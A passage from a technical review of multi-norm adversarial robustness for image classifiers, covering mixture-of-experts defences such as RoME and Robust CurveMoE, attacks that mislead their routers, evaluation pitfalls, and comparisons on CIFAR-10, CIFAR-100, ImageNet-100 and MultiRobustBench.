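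*RoME* uses dual-scale gating, which draws on both local and global features to tell the perturbation types apart. One scale may not be enough because attacks under different norms spread their changes differently. On a feature map with 1,024 positions, an ℓ1 attack might raise four positions by 5, and an ℓ∞ attack might raise every position by 0.02. Both raise the average over the map by about 0.02, so a gate that uses only the average can't distinguish them. The largest local change does distinguish them, since it is 5 for the ℓ1 attack and 0.02 for the ℓ∞ attack.

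The second measure, threat-guided gating diversification, is a training term that makes the gates use the experts differently for different perturbation types. The attack behind each training image is known, so such a term could, for instance, compare the average gate weights for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ images and penalise the mixture when they are too similar. The load-balancing losses common in other mixtures only even out each expert's total use. A router can do that without treating the attacks differently, for example by giving each of three experts a third of the images under every attack.

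The abstract of *RoME* claims higher union robustness and clean accuracy than the best earlier multi-norm training methods, and better robustness to unseen perturbations. It gives no accuracies, datasets or perturbation budgets that would allow a comparison with other methods.

Using more than one router can also prevent identical routing. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) adds routers as training moves on to new attacks. Each router combines experts in its own way, and a separate network guides the choice of router.

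### Robust CurveMoE: experts from a curve

Robust CurveMoE takes its experts from networks that already differ, rather than relying on training to make them diverge. Zhang and Wang train one network against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks, then join the two with the same kind of curve that Wang and colleagues use. They train the curve with MSD attacks over all three norms. Networks near either end of the curve are most robust to the attacks used to train that end, while accuracy under ℓ2 attacks peaks at two points in between.

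Training the curve is expensive, so Zhang and Wang update only 30% of its trainable weights ω and freeze the rest at their starting values. They prove a limit on the damage:

$$J(\omega_S^*) - J(\omega^*) \le \frac{L}{2}\,\big\|P_S^{\perp}\Delta^*\big\|^2.$$

J is the curve's training loss, ω* is the weights after full training, and ω*_S is the best weights when only those in the set S may change. Δ* is the change full training would make to the weights, and the norm on the right measures the size of that change on the frozen weights. L limits how quickly the gradient of J can vary.

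The proof takes the fully trained weights ω* and resets the frozen ones to their starting values. The gradient is zero at ω*, so this reset raises the loss by at most L/2 times the squared distance moved. Training only the unfrozen weights can reach the same point, so its best loss is no higher. For example, if full training would change three weights by 3, 1 and 0.5, freezing the last two raises the loss by at most 1.25 × L/2, and freezing the first two raises it by at most 10 × L/2.

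The weights to keep trainable are therefore those that would change most, but nobody knows which those are before training. Zhang and Wang use the squared gradient at the start of training as a proxy for this change, though the theorem doesn't cover that proxy. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, training the 30% of weights chosen this way gave an ℓ∞ accuracy on the curve of 16.4%, compared with 16.8% for training all the weights and 12.4% for training a random 30%.

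To choose the experts, Zhang and Wang sample networks along the curve and record each one's accuracy under the norm where it is lowest. They keep a network as a candidate if this accuracy is within a tolerance τ of the best one found. The table shows the rule on invented validation accuracies, with the ℓ1 specialist at t = 0 and the ℓ∞ specialist at t = 1.

| Position t | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Worst norm |
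|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | 34% | 33% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 59% | 27% | 35% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 57% | 23% | 38% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 17% | 36% | 20% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 56% | 5% | 31% | 22% | 5% |

The best worst-norm accuracy is 18%, so Zhang and Wang's tolerance of τ = 2 points keeps the networks at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. From these, they pick the most accurate network on clean images and the most accurate one under each of the three norms. Here the network at 0.4 has the highest clean and ℓ1 accuracy, so two of the four experts would start out identical. With τ = 0, all four would be identical at the start. Raising τ can reduce this redundancy but admit fragile experts. For example, τ = 6 admits the network at 0.2, which is much more accurate under ℓ1 attacks but fails on most ℓ∞ attacks.

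The clean expert has to pass the same test, so it is a robust network that happens to do well on unaltered images, unlike MoRE's clean expert, which had no robustness.

Only a few layers, three by default, get four versions. To choose them, Zhang and Wang compute each candidate layer's average squared gradient per weight under each norm's attack, average the results over the three norms, and select the layers with the highest scores. In a vision transformer, the candidates are the small fully connected networks inside each block. All other layers come from the one network in the candidate set whose weights are closest on average to those of the four specialists.

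Each selected layer has its own top-1 router. Three layers with four experts each give 4³ = 64 paths through the network, and an image can pass through the ℓ1 expert in one layer and the ℓ∞ expert in the next. Most of these combinations never occurred on the curve, so experts from different layers may not work well together. Zhang and Wang therefore freeze the shared layers and fine-tune the experts and routers on a loss that weights clean images by 0.4 and MSD attacks by 0.6.

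They also tried a warm-up phase for the routers and a load-balancing loss. Neither clearly changed union accuracy, which ranged from 18.2% to 18.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 39.5% to 39.7% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

### What Robust CurveMoE gains

Zhang and Wang tested a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 with the usual three budgets, and a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, on ImageNet-100 with ε1 = 75, ε2 = 2 and ε∞ = 4/255. They compared their mixture with MSD and with ERMC, which deploys a single network found by Wang and colleagues' curve method. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

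| Dataset | Method | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ERMC | 55.65% | 17.42% | 35.90% | 18.32% | 15.86% |
| | MSD | 54.72% | 24.85% | 33.16% | 17.63% | 15.21% |
| | Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100 | ERMC | 67.22% | 42.18% | 50.68% | 40.46% | 37.52% |
| | MSD | 69.90% | 62.10% | 49.80% | 38.20% | 35.84% |
| | Robust CurveMoE | 73.58% | 67.62% | 54.34% | 41.96% | 39.65% |

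Robust CurveMoE leads in every column. Its union accuracy is 2.37 points higher than ERMC's on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points higher on ImageNet-100. Its clean accuracy is higher than the better baseline's by 2.7 and 3.7 points, respectively. The largest gains over ERMC are under ℓ1, but ℓ∞ limits the mixture's union accuracy on both datasets. The ℓ1 budget on ImageNet-100 is also mild, less than a third of the 255 that Croce and Hein used on ImageNet.

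More expert layers help up to a point. These are the CIFAR-100 results:

| Expert layers | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% | 18.23% |
| 5 | 62.10% | 31.98% | 40.31% | 21.81% | 19.45% |
| 7 | 62.85% | 31.35% | 40.40% | 21.23% | 19.18% |

On ImageNet-100, union accuracy was 39.65% with three layers, 42.93% with five and 42.35% with seven. Zhang and Wang use three by default to limit training time and parameters, so their main comparison doesn't show the method at its most accurate.

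A looser tolerance also raises the standard scores. With τ = 10 on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy is 62.7% and ℓ∞ accuracy is 22.3%. But the mixture becomes easier to break with an attack on its router, which the next section examines.

It is less clear that routing by perturbation type produces these gains. Zhang and Wang don't report which experts the routers choose under each attack, and their training has no term like *RoME*'s to separate the types. The mixture also has more parameters than either baseline and is fine-tuned for a further 50 epochs on CIFAR-100. A single network from the curve with the same fine-tuning would be a useful control, as would a mixture with random routing.

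The comparison also has only two baselines, leaving out MAX, E-AT, RAMP and every earlier defence with a router. Zhang and Wang describe Robust CurveMoE as, to the best of their knowledge, the first multi-norm defence designed specifically for mixture-of-experts architectures. But MoRE combined a gate with experts for different norms in 2021, and *RoME* appeared on 7 July 2026, a month before Robust CurveMoE. Zhang and Wang cite neither. Their claim is easier to defend if it covers only top-1 routing between versions of a layer, because MoRE blends complete networks.

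### Generating the weights

A hypernetwork is a small network that outputs the weights of a larger one. *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains one hypernetwork for each perturbation type. Each hypernetwork generates a complete specialist, so the method reduces only storage.

Their hypernetwork has two linear layers that turn a short list of trainable numbers, called an embedding, into a block of 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 convolution weights. A layer with 256 input and 256 output channels needs sixteen such blocks. With embeddings of 128 numbers, the system stores 2,048 numbers for this layer, compared with 589,824 in an ordinary network. It also stores the hypernetwork itself, which all the layers share. Three hypernetworks for a ResNet-50 have 4.9 million parameters altogether, compared with 23.5 million for one ordinary ResNet-50 and 70.6 million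 for three. The system still has to run three full-sized networks on every image.

The system uses the prediction with the lowest entropy, without a trained router. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when one class has all the probability. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, where MNG-AC is Madaan and colleagues' method with generated noise.

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Worst case |
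|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 82.54% | 39.74% | 62.46% | 56.10% | 39.26% |
| MSD | 79.08% | 42.01% | 60.89% | 53.48% | 42.22% |
| MNG-AC | 77.92% | 41.40% | 62.64% | 62.30% | 41.31% |
| Three hypernetworks | 82.28% | 40.33% | 60.28% | 68.13% | 40.78% |
| The same three and a clean one | 90.18% | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

The worst-case column can't be strict union accuracy, because some of its entries are higher than the ℓ∞ accuracy in the same row. The hypernetworks have lower worst-case scores than MSD on this dataset and on the other two that Gong and colleagues tested. They lead on "trade-off accuracy", which is the mean of the five figures in the table and the accuracy under an averaged attack. A high clean or ℓ1 accuracy can raise that mean.

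The ℓ1 figure is doubtful. The ℓ1 hypernetwork alone scored 77.7% under ℓ1 attacks but 1.0% under ℓ2 attacks, while Croce and Hein's ℓ1 specialist scored 65.1% under ℓ2 attacks. This suggests that the hypernetwork overfitted to one ℓ1 attack.

The last row shows the danger of choosing by confidence. Suppose a robust specialist gives an attacked picture of a cat probabilities of 0.70 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", while the clean network gives 0.02 and 0.98. The entropies are 0.61 and 0.10, so the system picks the clean network's wrong answer. Gong and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness disappeared when they added a clean hypernetwork.

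Their ℓ1 hypernetwork is nearly as fragile, with 0.02% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, yet the system that includes it scores 40.33%. This may be because the hypernetwork's wrong answers are less confident than the clean network's. Alternatively, the attack may not have pushed the selection towards the hypernetwork, in which case a better attack would lower the 40.33%.

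## Can an attacker mislead the router?

An attacker who controls the router can send each image to the expert that handles it worst. With perfect routing, a system built from Croce and Hein's three WideResNet specialists for CIFAR-10 could reach a union accuracy of at most 52.0%. If the attacker chose the specialist, the system would withstand an attack only if all three specialists did, so its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks could not exceed the ℓ∞ specialist's 9.1%. Any real router falls between these two cases.

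### A router is part of the classifier

A router and its experts form one classifier, so any theorem about all classifiers applies to them. Tramèr and Boneh define two perturbation types as mutually exclusive if every model f has an average error of at least 1/|C| over the two attacks, where |C| is the number of classes. The definition makes most sense for two classes, where this threshold equals the error rate of guessing. With ten classes, the threshold is only 10%, while guessing is wrong 90% of the time. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on their artificial task meet the definition because they produce identical inputs from examples with opposite labels.

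If both types are equally common, the best possible router identifies the type with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1 + \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of attacked images. On the artificial task TV is zero, so the best router can only guess. The WideResNet example from an earlier section lost its advantage over MAX under ℓ∞ attacks when the router made about 17% random mistakes. To do better than that, the two kinds of attacked image would need a TV of at least 0.66.

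Nobody has measured this distance for photographs. It depends on the attacker as well as the dataset, because the attacker can choose perturbations that make the two distributions more alike.

### Does fooling the router weaken the attack?

Maini and colleagues argue that an attacker who tries to disguise the perturbation type from PROTECTOR faces a trade-off, because a perturbation that fools the type classifier is less effective against the specialist model that then handles the input.

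The argument holds only if a classifier can tell the perturbation types apart. This is possible on their toy task, but the attacks in Tramèr and Boneh's task erase every difference between the types. Photographs perturbed within the usual budgets are probably closer to the toy task. Even then, a difference only helps if the router uses it, and a trained router may rely on another cue that an attacker can easily fake.

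A small linear example illustrates the trade-off and its limits. Suppose an image has four values, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change each by up to 1. The attacker wants the router to send the image to the ℓ1 specialist and that specialist to misclassify it. A perturbation δ lowers the specialist's lead for the correct class by 3δ₁ + 2δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄, and it lowers the router's preference for the ℓ∞ specialist by δ₁ − δ₂ − 2δ₃ + 2δ₄.

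| Attack aimed at | Perturbation | Fall in the specialist's lead | Fall in the router's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist only | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 7 | 0 |
| The router only | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1 | 6 |
| Both | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 5 | 4 |

The first and fourth values help the attacker with both aims, but for the second and third the attacker must choose between them. If the router's preference starts at 3, the attacker has to lower it by more than 3, which limits the fall in the specialist's lead to just under 5.5 instead of 7. A specialist with a lead of 6 is therefore safe inside the pipeline, although it would fail on its own, while one with a lead of 4.5 fails either way.

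The trade-off between fooling the router and fooling the specialist is real but limited. It helps least when the router picks the wrong specialist, which is often easy to fool. Of the three WideResNets, the ℓ1 specialist already fails on 69.3% of images under ℓ∞ attacks, and the ℓ∞ specialist fails on 90.9% under ℓ1 attacks. An attacker who can mislead the router can therefore give up a good deal of strength and still break most of those predictions. PROTECTOR's reported gain of over 5% against the union supports the trade-off only to the extent that the attacks in the test targeted both stages together.

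An older defence by Abbasi and Gagné relied on a similar assumption. It combined a generalist, which covers all classes, with specialists that each cover a subset of them. For the ten digits of MNIST, this meant one generalist and twenty specialists. Abbasi and Gagné assumed that an attacker couldn't fool all of these at once, so disagreement would lower the ensemble's confidence and expose the attack. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested this with an attacker who knew about the whole ensemble, and the attack produced images that every member assigned to the same wrong class. Having to fool every member raised the distortion needed by 81.2% compared with attacking a single MNIST classifier, but the distortion was still small. The result is only a precedent here, because these specialists divided up classes rather than perturbation types.

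### Why standard attacks overlook the router

Under top-1 routing, any attack that follows gradients gets no information about how to change the router's choice. For example, an attacker may change an image's two values by δ₁ and δ₂, each between −1 and 1. The router at first picks expert A, whose lead for the correct class is 1 − 0.5δ₁. If δ₂ exceeds 0.6, the router switches to expert B, which misclassifies the image. PGD starts with both changes at zero and computes the gradient of A's loss, which depends only on δ₁. It raises δ₁ to 1, where A's lead is still 0.5, and leaves δ₂ at zero. The attack fails, although changing δ₂ alone would have succeeded.

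Random starting points would solve this in two dimensions, because one start in five has δ₂ above 0.6. They don't solve it for images. Suppose the router's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 values with weights of equal size w. An ℓ∞ attacker who pushes every value in the right direction changes the score by 3,072·εw. A random point in the ball changes it by an amount with standard deviation

$$\varepsilon w\sqrt{3{,}072/3} = 32\,\varepsilon w,$$

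which is 96 times smaller. A router preference that the attacker could overturn with a third of the budget is 32 standard deviations away from a random start.

AutoAttack's gradient-free component tries random changes to an image and keeps those that raise the loss. Moving the image halfway to the point where the router switches doesn't affect the loss, so the search discards that change.

Many mixtures multiply the chosen expert's output by its routing weight, which lets some gradient through the router. That gradient captures only how the prediction would change if the chosen expert's output were scaled up or down, not what a different expert would output.

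Under soft routing the attack can see the alternative. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* derives how strongly the output of such a mixture can react to small changes in the input. The bound has one term for the experts' own sensitivity and one for the router's. With two experts whose outputs are f₁ and f₂, a linear router with weight vectors s₁ and s₂, and routing weights p and 1 − p, the router's term is

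$$p\,(1-p)\,\big\|(f_1-f_2)(s_1-s_2)\big\|.$$

If the experts' outputs differ by 8 and the difference between the router's weight vectors has length 2, the slope of the mixed output through the router is 4 when the experts are tied and 0.16 when one of them has 99% of the weight. An image is therefore easiest to attack through the router when two experts are nearly tied and their outputs are very different. Top-1 routing replaces the steep slope near the tie with a jump, which an attacker who knows its location can exploit just as well.

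### Mixtures tested on a single norm

Some evidence suggests that routers are hard to exploit, but it comes mostly from mixtures whose experts are interchangeable. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* compares an ordinary vision transformer with a version in which every second feedforward layer has 32 experts, two of which process each image patch. The mixture had a lower ImageNet error on clean images (17.8% against 19.3%) and under attack over a wide range of ℓ∞ budgets. After adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255, its clean error was 49.8% against 51.7%, and it again had a lower error under attack over much of the range. The mixture needs more computation per image, 12.4 billion operations against 8.9 billion.

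The study measures how much an attack changes the routing by comparing the sets of experts chosen for each patch before and after the attack. The rate of change is the share of all the experts in either set that appear in only one of them. If one of a patch's two experts changes, the sets contain three experts in total and two of those appear in only one set, so the rate is two thirds. In the first expert layer, a 40-step PGD attack reached a maximum rate of about 0.2. A 100-step attack with AutoPGD, one of the self-tuning attacks in AutoAttack, raised the maximum to about 0.5. The mixture still kept its advantage over the ordinary transformer.

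Each expert in this model can process only a limited number of patches and ignores the rest, so an attacker might try to overload one expert. A further experiment tested this by adding the router's load-balancing losses to the attack, which gave no significant advantage.

After fine-tuning on ImageNet, every version with more than two experts was about equally robust, which further suggests that many of these experts were redundant. A mixture of specialists lacks the protection that redundant experts give, so these results are not very reassuring for it.

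*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* attacks the experts and the router separately. The attack on the experts looks for a perturbation while holding the routing weights at their values for the clean image. The attack on the router looks for a perturbation that changes those weights while the experts still receive the clean image. Each perturbation is then applied to the whole mixture. The table shows the accuracy of mixtures trained only on clean images. The CIFAR-10 mixture has four ResNet-18 experts and is attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The TinyImageNet mixture has four small vision transformers and is attacked with a budget of 2/255.

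| Attack optimised against | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | TinyImageNet, PGD | TinyImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole mixture | 52.54% | 14.25% | 34.53% | 14.24% |
| The experts | 3.11% | 2.95% | 29.21% | 26.11% |
| The router | 54.67% | 55.20% | 59.00% | 58.95% |

The paper attributes the experts' greater vulnerability to their being more complex than the router, which is a single fully connected layer. That explanation is reasonable for these mixtures, but the router attack was at a disadvantage because it tried to change the weights the router gives the experts whether or not this would cause an error.

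The first row shows that attacking the whole mixture can overstate its robustness. An undefended network should have almost no accuracy at 8/255, yet PGD against the whole CIFAR-10 mixture left 52.54%. The attack on the experts used the same budget and left 3.11%, so the whole-mixture attack missed adversarial examples for at least 49% of the test images. AutoAttack missed them for at least 11%. This probably happened because the router switched experts during the attack, which undid progress against the previous expert. On TinyImageNet, AutoAttack did better against the whole mixture than against the experts alone, so neither target always gives the stronger attack.

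After standard adversarial training with top-1 routing on CIFAR-10, the pattern reversed. Clean accuracy was 79.08%. It fell by 0.2 points to 78.91% under the attack on the router, by 5.2 points to 73.85% under the attack on the experts, and by 25.3 points to 53.74% under the attack on the whole mixture. Testing only the components would have made this mixture look much more robust than it was.

Training was also unstable. Clean and robust accuracy both dropped sharply between epochs 80 and 90, which the paper traces to the router switching to a different main expert on attacked images. Its remedy is to train the next expert in line as well, with the loss

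$$\ell_{CE}\big(F(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \beta\,\ell_{KL}\big(f_2(x+\delta),\,f_2(x)\big).$$

F is the mixture and f₂ is the expert with the second-largest routing weight on the attacked image. The second term penalises f₂ for giving different predictions on the attacked and clean versions, so a switch to f₂ should do less harm. β scales this penalty. Accuracy under PGD against the whole mixture rose from 53.74% to 69.09%, with clean accuracy at 77.81%.

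The 69.09% probably overstates true robustness. Croce and Hein's far larger WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.6% at the same budget under stronger attacks. The 69.09% was also measured with PGD against the whole mixture, a test that overestimated the undefended mixture's robustness by 49 points. Some of the 15-point gain may be real, but confirming that would require an attack that holds the routing fixed or steers it.

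In a multi-norm mixture, this remedy also removes most of the benefit of routing. If every expert the router might choose withstands every perturbation type, misrouting is harmless, but the experts are no longer specialists.

### Steering Robust CurveMoE to its ℓ1 expert

Zhang and Wang accept part of that price by using the tolerance τ to keep networks with a low worst-norm accuracy out of the expert pool. They test whether this is enough with an ℓ∞ attack that steers images to the ℓ1 expert. It maximises

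$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rt}},$$

where the first term is the ℓ1 expert's classification loss and the second grows as the router moves towards choosing that expert. The table compares it with AutoAttack under the same norm.

| Dataset | τ | ℓ∞, AutoAttack | ℓ∞, steered to the ℓ1 expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 19.71% | 14.58% | 5.13 |
| | 5 | 21.45% | 9.96% | 11.49 |
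| | 10 | 22.29% | 9.74% | 12.55 |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 41.96% | 38.18% | 3.78 |
| | 5 | 42.85% | 31.79% | 11.06 |
| | 10 | 47.53% | 15.67% | 31.86 |

Loosening τ improves the mixture's accuracy under AutoAttack but makes the mixture less robust. On ImageNet-100, raising τ from 2 to 10 increases ℓ∞ accuracy by 5.6 points under AutoAttack and lowers it by 22.5 points under the steered attack. A designer who tuned τ on AutoAttack alone would pick the worst of the three settings.

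The size of that fall also suggests that τ doesn't control the experts as tightly as intended. Raising τ from 2 to 10 allows networks whose worst-norm accuracy is at most 8 points lower than before, yet accuracy under the steered attack fell almost three times as much. The tolerance applies to complete networks on the curve, but the mixture recombines layers from several of them. With top-1 routing, the ℓ1 expert may receive few ℓ∞-attacked images during fine-tuning and lose robustness it had on the curve.

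Even the strict setting, τ = 2, changes the comparison with other defences. Zhang and Wang report a union accuracy of 18.23% for it on CIFAR-100, based on AutoAttack. They give one ℓ∞ budget per dataset, 8/255 for CIFAR-100, and name no other for the steered attack. If the budget is the same, every perturbation the steered attack finds is also available to the union attacker, and

$$\text{true union accuracy} \;\le\; 14.58\%.$$

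(This assumes that the 14.58% counts the predictions of the whole mixture and not those of the ℓ1 expert in isolation. Zhang and Wang discuss it as the mixture's robustness to the attack, which fits the first reading.)

The two baselines scored 15.21% (MSD) and 15.86% (the single network from a curve), so the mixture's lead of 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 disappears. This doesn't show that MSD is better, because its 15.21% is also an upper bound and the difference of 0.6 points is close to the variation between runs. But neither baseline has a router for an attacker to exploit, so AutoAttack is less likely to have overestimated their robustness by as much.

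On ImageNet-100, the steered attack lowers the bound from 39.65% to 38.18%. This is still above the baselines' 37.52% and 35.84%, but the lead over the stronger baseline shrinks from 2.1 points to at most 0.7.

These bounds could fall further. Zhang and Wang steered the router to only one of four experts, under one norm. They didn't report the natural counterpart, an ℓ1 attack that steers to the ℓ∞ expert, even though ordinary ℓ∞ specialists do badly under ℓ1 attacks. Their most accurate mixtures have five expert layers, and so more routers to mislead, but the published steered results cover only three layers.

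### Testing a routed defence

The steered attack can be improved, because a higher value of its objective doesn't always mean a more successful attack. Suppose one perturbation gives a classification loss of 3.0 and a routing term of 0. The ℓ1 expert is badly wrong, but the router picks another expert, which is right. A second perturbation gives 1.5 and 1.0, just enough for the router to pick the ℓ1 expert and for that expert to be wrong. The first perturbation has the higher total, so maximizing the objective selects the one that fails.

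For a mixture of complete classifiers with one top-1 router, there is an objective without this defect. Let rₖ be the router's score for expert k minus its highest score for any other expert, and let mₖ be expert k's highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the correct one. Ties aside, the mixture makes an error exactly when both are positive for some k, so the attacker should maximise

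$$\max_k\,\min\big(r_k,\; m_k\big).$$

For each expert, the attack targets whichever condition is further from being met. In the example above, making the ℓ1 expert more wrong would no longer help the attack while the router ignores that expert.

With three norms and four experts, this takes twelve attacks per image. Robust CurveMoE has three routers and 64 possible paths, so it would need 192. A tester would have to sample paths or find a shortcut. One shortcut is to replace each top-1 choice with a soft blend during the attack, so that gradients pass through the routers, and then check the resulting images on the original mixture. The test should also include attacks with the routing held fixed, because on CIFAR-10 they found far more errors than PGD did against the whole mixture.

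A convincing evaluation would keep AutoAttack under each norm, add attacks that steer the router within the same budgets, and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Zhang and Wang report accuracy under the steered attack in a separate column and leave it out of their union accuracy. Running the steering attacks with random restarts and more steps would show whether accuracy has stopped falling.

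It would also report each expert's accuracy under every norm when that expert handles all the images, and the share of images that every expert classifies correctly under attack. That share estimates the accuracy that would remain if the attacker fully controlled the routing. Counts of the experts chosen under each attack, along with a random-routing control, would show how much the router contributes.

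## How much accuracy and computation does each approach cost?

Most designers of multi-norm defences test them with their own choice of network, budgets and attacks. The closest to a common protocol is to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from random weights and test it with AutoAttack at the usual budgets. Croce and Hein ran five methods this way, and *RAMP* adds its own results to theirs. All six methods produce a single network, so the comparison doesn't cover mixtures.

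### Three prices on the same network

The table below lists three accuracy gaps calculated from those results, in percentage points. The clean gap is how far a method's accuracy on unaltered images falls below that of an ordinary ResNet-18, which scores 94.4%. The specialist gap is how far its accuracy under each norm falls below that of a ResNet-18 trained for that norm alone. Those specialists score 48.1% under ℓ∞, 68.7% under ℓ2 and 60.3% under ℓ1. The union gap is how far a method's union accuracy falls below its lowest accuracy on any single perturbation type.

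| Training | Clean price | Specialist price, ℓ∞ | Specialist price, ℓ2 | Specialist price, ℓ1 | Union gap | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 10.5 | 7.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 40.4% |
| AVG | 9.8 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 40.1% |
| E-AT | 12.2 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 42.4% |
| MSD | 13.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 1.0 | 43.9% |
| MAX | 14.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 11.7 | 1.7 | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 13.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 44.6% |

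Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from making the model robust to even one norm. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations alone lowers clean accuracy by 10.7 points. Covering the other two norms as well lowers it by at most 3.3 more, and SAT and AVG cause no additional loss.

The methods with the highest union accuracy protect ℓ∞, the norm with the lowest accuracy here, but lose accuracy under ℓ1. RAMP's ℓ∞ accuracy is 5.3 points higher than SAT's, and its ℓ1 accuracy is 5.7 points lower. A defender who expects mostly ℓ1 attacks would do better with SAT. AVG, MAX and MSD probably lose some ℓ1 accuracy because their training used older ℓ1 attacks. The top three methods perform about equally, given the variation between runs.

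The union gap is larger, between 2.1 and 3.0 points, when the same methods fine-tune an ℓ∞ specialist for three epochs. The fine-tuned networks have nearly equal ℓ∞ and ℓ1 accuracies, so the ℓ1 attack breaks a fair number of images that the ℓ∞ attack doesn't. Fine-tuned MAX has almost the same accuracy on its weakest norm as MAX trained from random weights (45.2% compared with 45.7%), but its union accuracy is 1.8 points lower.

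*RAMP* lists a union accuracy of 38.5% for the ℓ∞ specialist before fine-tuning, but that figure is the mean of the three per-type accuracies. The true union accuracy can be at most 7.7%, the model's ℓ1 accuracy.

### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) provides a leaderboard for defences against many attacks. It tests 16 trained CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks per model and 2,880 evaluations. Three of the types are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The others shift colours, move pixels, warp the picture, alter its JPEG representation (in two versions), or limit the change by LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. The ℓp tests use two attacks from AutoAttack to save time.

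Accuracies under such different attacks are hard to average, since 30% may be excellent under one and poor under another. The leaderboard therefore scores each model h under each attack P with a competitiveness ratio:

$$\text{CR}(h,P) = 100\times\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}.$$

The denominator should be the best accuracy that any model can reach under P. That value is unknown, so Dai and colleagues substitute the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against P, averaged over three runs. Under ℓ1 attacks, the MAX network from the table above scores 48.6% and the ℓ1 specialist scores 60.3%, so the MAX network's ratio is 100 × 48.6/60.3 = 80.6. A ratio can exceed 100 if the tested model is larger than the reference model or was trained on more data.

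One leaderboard ranks models by their mean ratio and the other by their lowest. A model can have a higher lowest ratio than another but lower union accuracy. Over the three norms in the ResNet-18 comparison, RAMP's lowest ratio, 80.1, is the worst of the six methods because RAMP falls furthest short of the ℓ1 specialist. E-AT's, 88.8, is the best. RAMP still has higher union accuracy than E-AT, because union accuracy is limited by the lowest absolute accuracy, which is the one under ℓ∞.

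The highest mean ratio on the leaderboard, 67.76, belongs to a WideResNet-28-10 trained with MNG-AC, the generated-noise method, against all three norms and with extra data. The same method scores 63.54 without extra data. A network trained only against ℓ2 attacks, but with a million synthetic images, scores 65.44, so extra data helped about as much on this measure as training against two more norms.

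The highest worst-case ratio on the leaderboard is 3.30. Since no reference model can exceed 100% accuracy, the model with this ratio must fall to 3.3% accuracy or less under some attack, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Its clean accuracy is 72.47%, compared with 88.87% for the model with the highest mean ratio. The low worst-case scores are weaker evidence against union training than they appear, because no model on the leaderboard had trained against all of the attacks. Attacks that displace pixels were generally the hardest.

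### The ranking depends on the budgets

*RAMP* also reports results with other budgets, still on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. The table gives union accuracies when one budget changes and the other two stay the same. RAMP's figures are for its default settings, which at the usual budgets score slightly lower than its best setting.

| Training | ε∞ = 2/255 | Usual budgets | ε2 = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
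| E-AT, from random weights | 55.4% | 42.4% | 25.5% |
| MAX, from random weights | 56.4% | 44.0% | 35.6% |
| RAMP, from random weights | 59.1% | 44.0% | 37.1% |
| E-AT, fine-tuned | 57.9% | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| MAX, fine-tuned | 60.0% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| RAMP, fine-tuned | 60.1% | 42.9% | 36.9% |
| *Weakest norm* | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |

At the usual budgets, MAX scores 1.8 points higher when trained from random weights than when fine-tuned. At ε∞ = 2/255, fine-tuning scores 3.6 points higher. RAMP shows the same reversal, with differences of about one point. A paper that compared the two approaches at only one set of budgets could therefore find either one better, depending on the budgets it used.

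Changing the budget for one norm can reverse how two methods rank under another. With ε∞ = 2/255, RAMP trained from random weights has 59.1% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks and E-AT has 55.4%. With ε∞ = 16/255, RAMP falls to 32.6% and E-AT to 47.7%, although ε1 is 12 in both tests. RAMP trains on whichever of its two attacks does more damage. With a larger ℓ∞ budget, that is more often the ℓ∞ attack, so RAMP trains less on ℓ1 attacks.

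Accuracy also varies much more with the perturbation budget than with the method. RAMP's union accuracy when trained from random weights is 57.4% at ε∞ = 4/255 and 44.0% at 8/255. This 13.4-point difference is about three times the gap between the best and worst methods in the first table, so a weak method tested at 4/255 would look far better than a strong one tested at 8/255. The three-norm models on the MultiRobustBench leaderboard were trained with an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, instead of 12, so their ℓ1 accuracies aren't comparable with those above.

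### How far to trust accuracy under one norm

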